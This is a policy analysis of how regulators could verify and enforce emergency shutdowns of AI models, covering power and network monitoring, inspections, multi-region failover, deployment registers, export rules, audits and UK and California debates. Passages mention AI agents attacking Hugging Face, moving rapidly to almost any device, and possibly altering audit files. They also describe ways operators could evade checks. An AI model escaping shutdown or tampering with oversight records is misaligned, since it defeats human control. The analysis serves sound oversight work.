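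To check that a chip was idle, a regulator could read a record of its past work when it restarts. Baker and colleagues outline a scheme in which the chip signs a certificate for every job, and its protected startup software prevents the operator from deleting or skipping certificates. They mention an open-source version with limited functions. The UK AI Security Institute has used related hardware features in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing confidential material. Neither project tried to prove that a chip had been idle.

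Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough for this. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in such security technologies from Intel and AMD. An operator that could forge a signature could forge the report. Replacing millions of insecure chips would take years.

### Inspectors, staff and satellites

Inspectors can observe directly what instruments measure only indirectly. They can check that the breakers are open, trace a cable that isn't on the plans and listen for pumps. A running rack gives off so much heat that they might find it by walking through the halls, unless it is in a room they don't know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with that problem by visiting nuclear facilities during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. Krawec (2026) goes through the agency's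 methods one by one in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* to see which might suit AI.

Checking the breakers and cables of a rack might take two minutes, so one inspector would need almost 27 hours to check all 800. Checking a random sample of 136 would take about four and a half hours. If 16 racks are still running, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is running, the chance falls to 17%.

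Inspectors can also interview the technicians. Baker and colleagues suggest sending all relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the verifier controls, so that the operator can't tell who has reported something. Staff reports need no new technology, but they work best against violations that involve many people, and keeping 16 racks running might take only two or three people.

Satellites are most useful when inspectors can't get in. Infrared images can show whether the cooling equipment is still giving off heat. Landsat, a public source, passes over a site only about every eight days and records heat in blocks 100 metres wide. Commercial images can be sharper and more frequent, but a satellite is still unlikely to distinguish 3 megawatts from 5. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because operators could evade them, for example by building underground.

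### Methods designed for treaties

Much of this research concerns international agreements on AI, under which rival states would have to check each other's compliance. Baker and colleagues find that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, based on security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. A full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and using several would make cheating much harder.

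*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is a second major study, led from the University of Oxford. It assesses several possible agreements under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, according to a summary of the same title by IAPS, a research group that contributed to the study. The study also includes the idea of a "digital perimeter", which Cankaya and colleagues build on.

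These methods are not fully suited to emergency shutdowns. Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of chips over several months, whereas compliance with a shutdown order may depend on whether 72 chips are running in the next hour. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce agreements, also describes a threshold of computing power below which a violation isn't possible, but for a dangerous model that already exists, that threshold might be a single rack.

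Baker and colleagues think a small deployment could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error and would involve too few people for staff reports to be reliable. Only the chips' own security features and network taps might work at that scale, and both need much more development.

A full shutdown is easier to verify than a treaty in one respect, because every job is a violation and the regulator doesn't have to decide which ones are legitimate. The regulator can treat any unexplained heat, current or traffic as suspicious, which is probably why simple instruments are more useful for verifying a shutdown than a treaty.

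| Evidence | How soon after the order | Stage of development, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator logs | Minutes | In use |
| Test requests | Seconds | In use |
| Site power meter | Seconds with a live feed; often 15 minutes with a billing meter | In use; detecting training from its rhythm tested only in simulation |
| Coolant temperature | Perhaps half an hour | Ordinary instruments; proposed as a cross-check |
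| Current probes at the chip | Seconds | Laboratory demonstrations on single chips |
| Network traffic | Seconds for volume; longer for content | Volume counters in use; hashing device only designed |
| Signed hardware reports | Seconds | Attestation in shipped chips; complete work records proposed |
| Inspectors | Hours, or longer if they have to travel | Established in nuclear verification; proposed for AI |
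| Satellite images | Hours to days | In use for finding and tracking sites |

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Only one government order is known to have forced an AI company to withdraw released models. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

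Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. It left its other models running. Fortune (2026) reported at 12:25 a.m. that access had ended late on Friday, so the withdrawal took less than seven hours. Anthropic probably spent some of that time reading the letter and deciding how to comply.

None of these accounts mentions an outside check. Customers unintentionally provided one for the public service. Anthropic says it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people, and many would have noticed if it had kept working. But customers couldn't tell whether a foreign employee still had access, or whether the models were still running inside the company. The order didn't clearly require Anthropic to stop running them, and the company's statement mentions only access.

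Outsiders also could not check Anthropic's conduct against the text of the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order did not go through interagency review, which a senior Commerce Department official said the law did not require.

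By the end of June, the department had also authorised release to specific trusted partners. That would have complicated any outside check, because an inspector who found a replica running would have had to determine who it was serving. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the department lifted the controls on June 30 and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day. The episode shows that a willing company can withdraw a product within hours, but it is little evidence of whether a government could detect a company that only pretended to.

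### Watching the site and checking before restart

Once inspectors are satisfied that the hypothetical site is off, they can make it easier to monitor. They could put numbered seals on the open breakers and install cameras that reveal tampering, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. They could also temporarily replace the main meter with one that has a range of 5 megawatts. At the same 0.5% accuracy, its error would be only 25 kilowatts, a fifth of what one rack uses. If the site draws a steady 3 megawatts while shut down, restarting one rack would raise the reading by about 4%. The operator should keep the pumps and ventilation at fixed settings so that a hot afternoon doesn't cause a false alarm.

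Monitoring has to continue for as long as the order is in force, since an operator could wait a week and then switch on a few racks at night.

Before a restart, the regulator needs to know which model it is approving. It can compare a hash of the weights with one it took from the preserved copy on the day of the shutdown. If they match, the model hasn't changed, and the operator has to explain why it is now safe. If the operator has retrained the model to fix a fault, the hashes will differ. The regulator should then ask where the retraining took place, since the site was supposed to be off, and have someone test the new version.

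In the Anthropic case, the public can't tell what the government checked. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department lifted the controls after the company added safeguards. Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. DW reports that Anthropic would cooperate with the government on an AI protocol.

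The restart rule for the invented site allows ten replicas to run for 24 hours before the rest restart. During that day, the regulator can compare the power, heat and traffic of ten working racks with the readings from the closed site. It can also make new recordings for any current probes, while inspectors are present to make sure nothing else is running.

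## Workloads spread over several clouds and countries

A popular AI service usually runs at several sites, often in several countries, so a regulator who shuts down one site may change nothing for the service's users.

Developers spread their replicas for ordinary commercial reasons. One cloud provider may not have enough free chips, or may charge too much for them, and some customers want their data to stay in their own country. Replicas in several places also let the service survive a fire or a power failure at one site. Cloud providers help by dividing their data centres into regions designed so that a fault in one doesn't spread to the others.

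A developer normally stores a copy of the model weights in each region, so that new replicas can start there without fetching the weights from elsewhere. Some developers also let cloud companies sell their models. For example, Anthropic's Claude models are available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. Each of these arrangements adds a company that may have to help shut a model down.

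### How failover moves the work

A global load balancer, which distributes requests among regions, checks every few seconds whether each region is working. Suppose it checks every ten seconds and someone opens the breakers at a British site at 14:00:

1. The British region misses the checks at 14:00:10, 14:00:20 and 14:00:30.
2. After the third miss, the load balancer takes Britain off its list and sends new requests to the other regions.
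3. Users' software repeats the requests that the cut interrupted, and the other regions answer them.
4. As those regions get busier, another program starts more replicas on spare machines there, or rents more machines if the developer's account allows it.

When a facility shuts down under an order, the load balancer moves its traffic to other sites, following rules an engineer wrote months earlier to handle fires and broken cables. The service therefore keeps running without anyone having decided to defy the order. The building operator may have obeyed it in full, and the developer may not yet have heard of it.

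Everything that controls the overall service may also be outside the British region. According to A-Team Insight, a domestic order may affect only one node in a chain whose control software and backup systems are in other countries. To prevent failover, someone has to turn off rerouting and automatic renting before the first region stops, and the person with access to those settings may work abroad.

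### Closing the largest of three regions

A hypothetical service can handle 100 units of work, with 40 in Britain, 35 in Sweden and 25 in Singapore. Each unit requires ten replicas, so the service has 1,000 replicas. Users currently need 60 units, and the load balancer keeps every region 60% busy.

If a British minister orders the British region to close, the service loses 40% of its capacity. The other two regions can handle 60 units, exactly what users need, so the service still does all its work. Answers would probably slow down because the remaining replicas would have no spare capacity, but a user in London might not notice.

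| Regions closed | Capacity left | Share of demand the service can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 60 | 100% |
| Sweden | 65 | 100% |
| Singapore | 75 | 100% |
| Britain and Singapore | 35 | 58% |
| Britain and Sweden | 25 | 42% |
| Sweden and Singapore | 40 | 67% |
| All three | 0 | 0% |

No single country can interrupt this service by closing the sites on its territory. If demand fell to 25 units at night, even Britain and Sweden together couldn't interrupt it. If only Britain closed its sites, the developer could restore its old margin by renting 40 units in a fourth country.

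The share of demand met is a commercial measure and understates the remaining danger. If the sites in Britain and Sweden were closed, most users would get error messages, but 250 replicas would still be running in Singapore, and an attack might need only one replica.

### What the British regulator could verify

Meters, inspectors and the other evidence available at a single site would let the regulator confirm that the 400 British replicas had stopped. The other 600 would be outside its reach, so it could not confirm that the model had stopped altogether.

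A regulator could send the model a request from London, but an answer wouldn't show where the replica that produced it was running. The response time would be little help. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so it could reach the far side of the Earth and return in about a fifth of a second. A large model often takes longer than that to produce its first word, so a reply after half a second could have come from almost anywhere.

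A lack of response to the regulator's test requests would be just as hard to interpret. The developer could have stopped the model, or it could have blocked British internet addresses and kept serving everyone else. The regulator would need to send test requests from other countries to tell the difference.

Network records from the British site also would not show whether the weights had left the country during the emergency. There were already copies in Sweden and Singapore long before the order, so no large transfer would have been necessary.

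If the developer had a British office, the regulator could demand its records for all three regions and compare the British figures with what its inspectors had found. A perfect match would be only a weak reason to trust the Swedish and Singaporean figures, because a dishonest developer would be most careful with the figures it knew the regulator could check.

### Who knows where the copies are

No government appears to keep a list of where each powerful model is running or where its weights are stored. The developer may not have a complete list either. When OpenAI wanted to stop its own research models in July 2026, it took ten days to find the last version. Besides the running replicas, there may be copies of the weights in each region's storage, in backups, on engineers' test machines and on the disks of servers that used to run the model.

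Other companies each know part of the answer:

| Party | What it normally knows | What it often doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Building operator | Which company rents each hall, and how much power the racks draw | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Cloud provider | The account holder, the machines rented and the volume of traffic | Which model a tenant runs, and who a reseller's customers are |
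| Reseller | Its own customers | What they run |
| Developer | The replicas it has deployed | Stolen or downloaded copies, and copies its staff have forgotten |

Cloud providers have limited knowledge of what their tenants run, partly because tenants encrypt their stored data and traffic. Some machines also offer confidential computing, in which the chip encrypts the tenant's data in memory with keys that the provider's administrators can't read. Providers usually also promise in their contracts not to look at customers' data. Hospitals and banks would be unlikely to rent the machines without these protections, so a law that simply removed them would do a lot of damage.

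A provider can stop a tenant's work without seeing it, by switching off everything the tenant rents. It does need to see the work if the order covers only one of the tenant's models, or if the regulator wants proof that the tenant has stopped that model and left the others running.

Resellers make it harder to identify the developer behind a workload. Suppose the invented developer rents its Singapore machines from a small company, which rents them from a large cloud provider, which leases the hall from a building operator. A regulator that starts with the building has to go through three companies to reach the developer. If each company takes 40 minutes to find the right contract and reply, this takes two hours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran partly on a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and Modal's customer records would have listed that customer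 rather than OpenAI.

If a developer has released a model's weights openly, everyone who has downloaded them is in effect a separate operator. A regulator could order cloud providers to refuse to run the model, if they could recognise it, but the order would not reach people who run it on their own chips. Some agents may not need much equipment, since Colgan and colleagues note that some already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device.

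The last obstacle is that a British direction doesn't legally bind a data centre operator in Sweden, who might break a contract or Swedish law by obeying it. The United States has the same problem, even though many of the leading developers are based there.

### A register of deployments

Regulators could address missing information by requiring developers to register every place where a model may run. A-Team Insight recommends that firms keep inventories of their AI systems, registers of models and maps of what depends on them. A regulator could require similar records and hold a copy.

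Replica numbers change by the hour, so a register of current numbers would always be out of date. A more useful register would list, for each region, the maximum number of replicas, the provider, any reseller, every storage location for the weights, and a contact who can stop the replicas at any hour. The developer could supply current numbers through a live feed.

The register also has to identify the model, which may take more than one hash of its weights. A developer that uses several clouds may run the same model on different kinds of chip, and often converts the weights to a different numerical format for each. Every version then has a different hash, as does any version that has been trained even slightly further. The developer would have to register each hash and state which original model it came from. Otherwise, an order to stop the model with a particular hash could shut down the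 version running in Sweden but not the one in Singapore.

Cloud invoices could help the regulator check the entries. If the Swedish entry allows 350 replicas of 72 chips each, the provider should charge for 25,200 chips. An invoice for 25,344 would mean 144 extra chips, enough for two unregistered replicas. The extra chips might only be spares, but the regulator could ask about them. This method is much weaker if the developer runs several models in Sweden, because the invoice shows only the total.

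A register would mainly help with model versions that companies have lost track of, because a developer like OpenAI would have to look for them before an emergency. A thief wouldn't register a stolen copy, and neither would most people who had downloaded open weights.

### Customer identification and the US remote-access rule

Governments could instead require cloud providers to find out who their customers are, as banks must. Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* describes a 2024 US proposal that would have required cloud infrastructure providers to carry out due diligence and report to the government. A narrower requirement took effect on November 19, 2026.

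The new duty comes from export controls. Since 2009, the Commerce Department had held that selling remote use of a computer was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A company that couldn't lawfully receive advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely prevents this. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that changed the term.

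An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre starts serving such a company after the sale, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

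To comply, a data centre must establish where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed places, and know how much computing power the customer receives. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, so a data centre that relies on the exemption presumably also has to learn something about what the customer is doing.

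The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, enough for ten replicas of 72 chips each. It would take fewer of the newer, faster chips to reach the threshold, but a customer could still run at least a few replicas below it. The threshold makes sense for a rule aimed at large-scale computing by Chinese companies, but a shutdown rule would need a much lower one.

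The rule's treatment of multiple sites would suit a shutdown mandate better. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition fits the invented service in Britain, Sweden and Singapore. A shutdown order could use it to cover all linked sites, so that an operator couldn't comply by closing one while the others took over its work.

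The rule doesn't provide for shutdown, however. The bureau's summary lists the licence for remote access, new licences for chips going to five countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), tighter checks on chip factories, and the repeal of an earlier rule. None of these gives anyone the power to stop a running workload or a way to check that one has stopped. The penalties affect the supply of chips, so a data centre that lost its licence might be unable to expand, but nothing in the summary indicates that anyone would switch off its existing machines.

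The rule would also reveal little about the invented service. If the developer is American, a data centre would have little left to check after confirming that, and it wouldn't have to ask which model the developer was running. The earlier *AI Diffusion Rule*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025 but never enforced, came closer to addressing the model itself. It treated a cloud provider's plan to help certain foreign companies train a model whose weights were under export control as a warning sign. The new rule repeals that control.

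Still, the rule shows that one country can impose duties on data centres in many others by attaching conditions to the chips. A later rule could make a tested cut-off mechanism a condition of the licence. Foreign customers would probably object, as they would to a switch built into the chip, and the condition would not affect chips made without US technology.

### Recognising the workload from outside

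A provider that can't read its tenants' encrypted data can still measure their electricity use and network traffic. The laboratory methods described earlier can separate training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, at least on a single chip. A provider could use them to look for tenants whose workloads don't match their declared purpose.

Even 97% accuracy would produce many false alarms if the provider searched all its tenants. Suppose it has 2,000 tenants, of which 20 are secretly running large-scale inference, and the method is right 97% of the time about both kinds. The provider would flag about 19 of the 20, but also about 59 of the 1,980 innocent tenants, so about three-quarters of those flagged would be innocent. Watching for longer than five seconds should improve these figures, but nobody has tested the methods on a commercial cloud.

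A more basic problem is that identifying a workload as inference doesn't identify the model being run. If a regulator orders one model shut down and the tenant runs three of similar size, power readings may show that two-thirds of the work continues but not which model has stopped. The method suits orders against a whole tenant, because any work at all is then evidence of a violation.

### Duties that follow the model

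Normally, only the developer can stop every authorised replica in every country. A mandate can therefore require the developer to stop the model wherever it runs. In the invented example, the developer's staff could turn off the rerouting and set the number of replicas to zero in all three regions within minutes, without involving Swedish or Singaporean officials.

A US government order to a single American company can cut off users abroad, as happened when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. Users in other countries lost access the same evening. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* complains that the order cut Britain off from the technology "without any warning". It took effect there without any British authority having to recognise or enforce it.

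A British order to an American developer would be much weaker than an American one. Britain could fine the company's local subsidiary or ban the company from selling in Britain, but a ban would block only British users and leave the model running. The country where a developer has its headquarters therefore has a power that other countries lack, and those countries may have good reason to dislike a shutdown system that depends on that power.

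Verification is also harder than compliance, because the developer can issue a command in three countries at once but a regulator needs evidence from each of them. The regulator could require the developer to secure this evidence in advance through its cloud contracts. The Swedish provider would agree to send the regulator its own record of when the machines stopped, and any reseller would have to include the same term in the contract with its own supplier. This step seems useful and easy to take, since it needs no treaty. It fails if a provider refuses the term or if the provider's government forbids it to send such records abroad.

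A duty on the developer also fails if the developer has lost control of the model or someone else has the weights, so the mandate needs duties on cloud providers too, like those in SB 1047.

### Recognising foreign orders and inspections

Countries could agree in advance to carry out each other's shutdown orders, but a model with replicas in several countries would keep running until the slowest country acted. If Britain issued an order at 14:00 and Sweden confirmed it in 20 minutes, but Singapore, where it was already 22:00, took two hours, the last replica would stop at 16:00. Reliability also falls as countries are added. If each country has a 95% chance of acting in time, independently of the others, three countries will all succeed about 86% of the time, and ten will all succeed about 60% of the time.

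Automatic recognition of shutdown orders would be fastest, but it would let any member close businesses in all the others. A government might issue an order out of panic or to hurt a foreign competitor. Most countries would insist on a right to refuse, and deciding whether to refuse takes time.

One compromise would have each country stop the model for 24 hours on receiving a properly signed order, while its own officials decide whether the stop should continue. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime already works somewhat like this for evidence. Its members keep contact points open at all hours and can ask each other to preserve computer data quickly, before the slower decision about handing it over. Stopping a service is far more disruptive than saving a file, so governments would probably accept the idea only for a short list of grave emergencies.

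British inspectors have no authority to enter a Swedish data centre, so Britain would have to rely on Swedish inspectors' reports. The two countries would first have to agree on what "stopped" means. If Sweden's inspectors checked that users had lost access, but Britain's rule required the weights to be cleared from the chips, a truthful Swedish report wouldn't show whether the data centre had met Britain's rule. Britain would also have to trust that Swedish officials weren't protecting a large local employer. Joint inspection teams, or letting each country's inspectors observe the other's drills, would give that trust some basis.

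None of this applies to a site in a country outside the agreement. Members could refuse to sell it chips, block its traffic or pressure its government, but these measures are slow, and none would confirm that a replica there had stopped.

### The British government's objection

The British government cited foreign AI systems as a reason not to have a national shutdown switch. On September 11, 2026, the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access to AI systems in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

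Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is very worried about advanced AI, also doubted that a switch would help. He told the BBC that turning off access in an emergency "will do little to protect you", and he warned that Britain would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligent systems from the United States.

Before the government replied, supporters had argued that the power was needed as a "vital safety net", as Fadilpašić (2026) reported on September 3 in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Lord Clement-Jones led the effort in the Lords. Alex Sobel had proposed the Commons clause with the backing of Control AI, which Computer Weekly describes as a group campaigning for stricter regulation of AI. Calling the power a safety net is a modest claim, because the power could fail in some emergencies and still give ministers something to use in others.

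The government is right about the invented service. Closing the British region wouldn't stop the model, and blocking British users would do even less, since an agent in Singapore could keep attacking British hospitals over the internet. A British shutdown switch would be almost useless if the danger is a superintelligent system in a foreign data centre.

But the objection applies to only part of the proposal. Sobel's clause would let ministers shut down data centres in Britain as well as AI systems, and some emergencies would depend on those data centres. A-Team Insight thinks such powers could work for a concentrated workload hosted in the UK, and could stop a training run there. An attacker might also use British machines against targets in other countries, which would then need Britain to be able to shut those machines down.

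Another problem with the argument is that every country could make it. If they all declined to build a switch because foreign replicas would keep running, the host countries could never stop the service in the example. International cooperation depends on national powers, because a British official can't carry out a valid Swedish request without the legal power to do so.

A better reason for caution is Britain's dependence on foreign companies. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. If more of the computing Britain uses were in Britain, a national switch would reach more of it. Ministers also worry about the opposite risk. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds,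 told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models.

### The Manchester Compact

The government's alternative is an international agreement. On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek what Burnham calls a Manchester Compact. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated such principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

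The Compact is still a proposal. Its announced subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. They don't include a duty to shut a system down at another country's request, or a procedure for confirming that a system has stopped. Negotiators could add the duty under human oversight and the procedure under independent checks, but they could also sign a text that covers all four subjects and omits both.

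The G20 would be a useful place to start, because its members include the United States and China. Singapore attends some meetings as a guest but isn't a member. Even if every G20 country agreed to stop the hypothetical service and proved that it had, 250 replicas could remain.

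## Auditing operators and enforcing the duty

A shutdown test shows whether the mechanism worked on one day, while an audit checks whether the operator has kept it working, kept accurate records and repaired the faults that tests revealed. No general shutdown duty is in force, so no regulator appears to have done such an audit yet. The procedure below applies ordinary auditing practice to the invented site, and its figures and deadlines are illustrative.

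### An audit from start to finish

The auditor begins with the register of covered systems and sites, which should list every model, rack and storage location that a shutdown order would reach. Because the developer wrote the register, the auditor compares it with records that others keep for other purposes, such as the building operator's list of powered racks and the cloud provider's invoices.

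The auditor next compares the operator's shutdown plan with the legal requirements and the live system. If the plan names six trained staff, all six should still work for the operator. If it includes a shutdown script, the script's hash should match that of the script on the live system.

The auditor then asks for the records of every shutdown test since the last audit, including failed and abandoned ones, and works from the raw logs rather than summaries. A summary might list a drill as taking 11 minutes when the logs show that the engineer started timing on opening the message, eight minutes after it arrived. The drill would therefore have taken 19 minutes, breaking the 15-minute limit.

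On site, the auditor picks racks at random, checks what each one is running and traces its power cables back to the manual cut-off. The auditor also interviews the staff who would carry out a shutdown order, one at a time, choosing them from the rota so that the operator can't offer only its best people. Asking engineers to demonstrate the steps is better than asking whether they know them, because an engineer who knows the procedure may still lack the right password. Contractors and former employees may know about faults that current staff won't mention. Johnson reports that California's expert panel recommended extending the state's whistleblower protections to both groups.

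After the interviews, the auditor watches a live test, having chosen its time and type, and records who knew about it beforehand.

The auditor grades each finding in the report by its effect on a shutdown. If a fault would prevent a shutdown or delay it past the limit, the operator has to put a temporary safeguard in place the same day, for example by posting a technician beside the breakers, and make a permanent repair within seven days. Lesser faults might have a deadline of 30 days, and paperwork errors 90 days. The auditor closes a finding only after repeating the check that failed.

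Deadlines need penalties, and a California law on insurers provides a model. *California Insurance Law Holds Insurers Accountable for Exam Violations* (Alin, 2026) reports that from January 2027 the state can fine an insurer up to $20,000 per violation for not fixing problems found in a state examination. Fines of that size would be far too small for AI companies, but a similar rule would let a regulator penalise an operator for a missed repair without waiting for the fault to matter in an emergency.

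A yearly audit goes out of date when the site changes. The operator should therefore have to report any new hall, scheduler, cloud provider or main model, and the auditor should return to check the change and whatever depends on it.

### A cluster missing from the shutdown script

Suppose the developer adds a hall with 32 racks to try out a new model. The team running it installs a separate scheduler so that its experiments won't disturb the main service. The shutdown script and the register both copy their list of racks from the main scheduler every morning, so on the day of the audit both list the same 760 racks and omit the 32 new ones. The last full drill stopped every rack on the list in 13 minutes, and a reviewer who read only the documents would find nothing wrong.

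The building operator's electrical records show 792 racks with power under the developer's contract. An auditor who compared the two totals would find the gap in minutes.

Random sampling could also find the 32 missing racks, but only if auditors draw the sample from the electrical records, because the register omits those racks. A sample of 70 racks from the electrical records has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A witnessed full stop could also reveal them, because they would keep drawing about 4 megawatts after everything else had stopped.

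The written finding should identify the cause as well as the gap. If the developer only adds the 32 racks to the script, the script will miss the next cluster that has its own scheduler. A more lasting fix would be to build the register from the electrical records and have the building operator refuse power to any unlisted rack.

### The evidence file

An auditor should keep enough evidence for someone who wasn't at the audit to check its conclusions. For the invented site, the audit file would contain the following:

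| Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The register, with the electrical records and invoices used to check it | Shows whether the audit covered every rack |
| The plan, script and wiring diagrams, with dates and hashes | Shows which versions the auditor reviewed, in case the operator changes them |
| Raw logs of every test since the last audit | Lets a reader recalculate the times and count the failures |
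| The list behind the random sample, the method of selection and the results | Shows that the operator didn't choose the racks |
| The staff rota and interview notes | Shows whether enough people could act at every hour |
| The test order, job logs and meter readings from the witnessed test | Lets a reader compare the operator's account with an independent measurement |
| Findings, deadlines, repairs and repeat checks | Shows whether the operator fixed each fault |
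| The auditor's fees and other ties to the operator | Lets a reader judge the auditor's independence |
| Requests that the operator refused | Shows what the audit left out |

The auditor should store the file away from the operator's systems, where neither its staff nor its models can alter it.

### A regulator's own inspectors

Inspectors employed by a regulator don't need the operator's future business, and the law can give them the right to enter the facility. Their usual weakness is a lack of technical expertise, because engineers who understand large AI clusters can earn far more at the companies they would inspect.

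Britain plans to have its communications regulator, Ofcom, oversee data centres under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the UK government, Ofcom would be able to request information, inspect sites, interview staff and enter premises. It could also order interim security measures and impose daily fines for continuing breaches. The law firm Gowling WLG expected the Bill to become law later in 2026 and the duties to start only after further regulations.

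These powers cover most of what a shutdown audit needs. Ten operators earn 80% of the industry's revenue, so a small team could oversee much of it. But Ofcom's task would be to keep data centres secure and their services running. Its inspectors would check that the computing survives a power failure, but they would have no reason to check whether anyone could stop it unless Parliament added a duty like the one in Sobel's amendment.

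The rules would also leave gaps, because they would apply only to data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own needs. An AI company could run 79 racks like those at the invented site in its own building without being regulated by Ofcom, and each rack could hold a complete replica. At shared sites, the duties would fall on the data centre operator, so Ofcom might have no power to question the tenant's engineers who maintain the shutdown script.

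### Auditors hired by the operator

California has started building a system of private auditors. Governor Newsom signed two laws on the subject in September 2026 and later told state agencies to speed up their work on both.

SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors qualify and how they can lose their status. An approved auditor may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

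AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct certain audits without registering. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

The laws forbid the most obvious conflicts of interest but allow others. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only prohibits seeking, negotiating for or accepting the job during the audit, so an auditor could apply within days of signing a favourable report.

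A bigger limitation is that SB 813 doesn't require any AI company to be audited. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026. SB 53, California's current law on frontier models, originally included independent audits from 2030, but an Assembly committee analysis lists them among the provisions removed to address opposition. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that the state has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to find out whether companies comply.

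The new rules may not apply to shutdown audits. AB 1405 restricts "covered" audits, which SB 813 defines as those that assess controls needed to comply with state law. No California law requires a shutdown capability, so an audit of one would probably count only if the developer had promised that capability in the safety framework SB 53 requires it to publish.

Earlier drafts of SB 813 gave companies a stronger incentive to volunteer. One would have made certification a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by an AI system, and a later one would have created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as conclusive. The change is sensible because legal protection would have encouraged companies to look for lenient auditors. However, it also gives them less reason to hire an auditor.

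METR's Rif Saurous described the pressure to stay on good terms with clients. Paying auditors market rates can't remove that pressure, because an auditor can lose a client even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence.

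### Auditors assigned by the state

According to Johnson, California's November report proposed that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. If the state chose the auditor, a company couldn't replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. The report also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing cluster. That seems unwise, because it would make thorough audits more expensive.

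AB 1, a bill introduced on December 7, would go further by placing state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers. Its strongest requirements would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The bill would therefore cover a developer that kept its models for internal use. It would also let the state issue emergency orders to contain an incident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill and expects it to pass in similar form, provided that its technical problems are fixed.

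Federal law could block a state shutdown mandate. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft in Congress that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced the draft.

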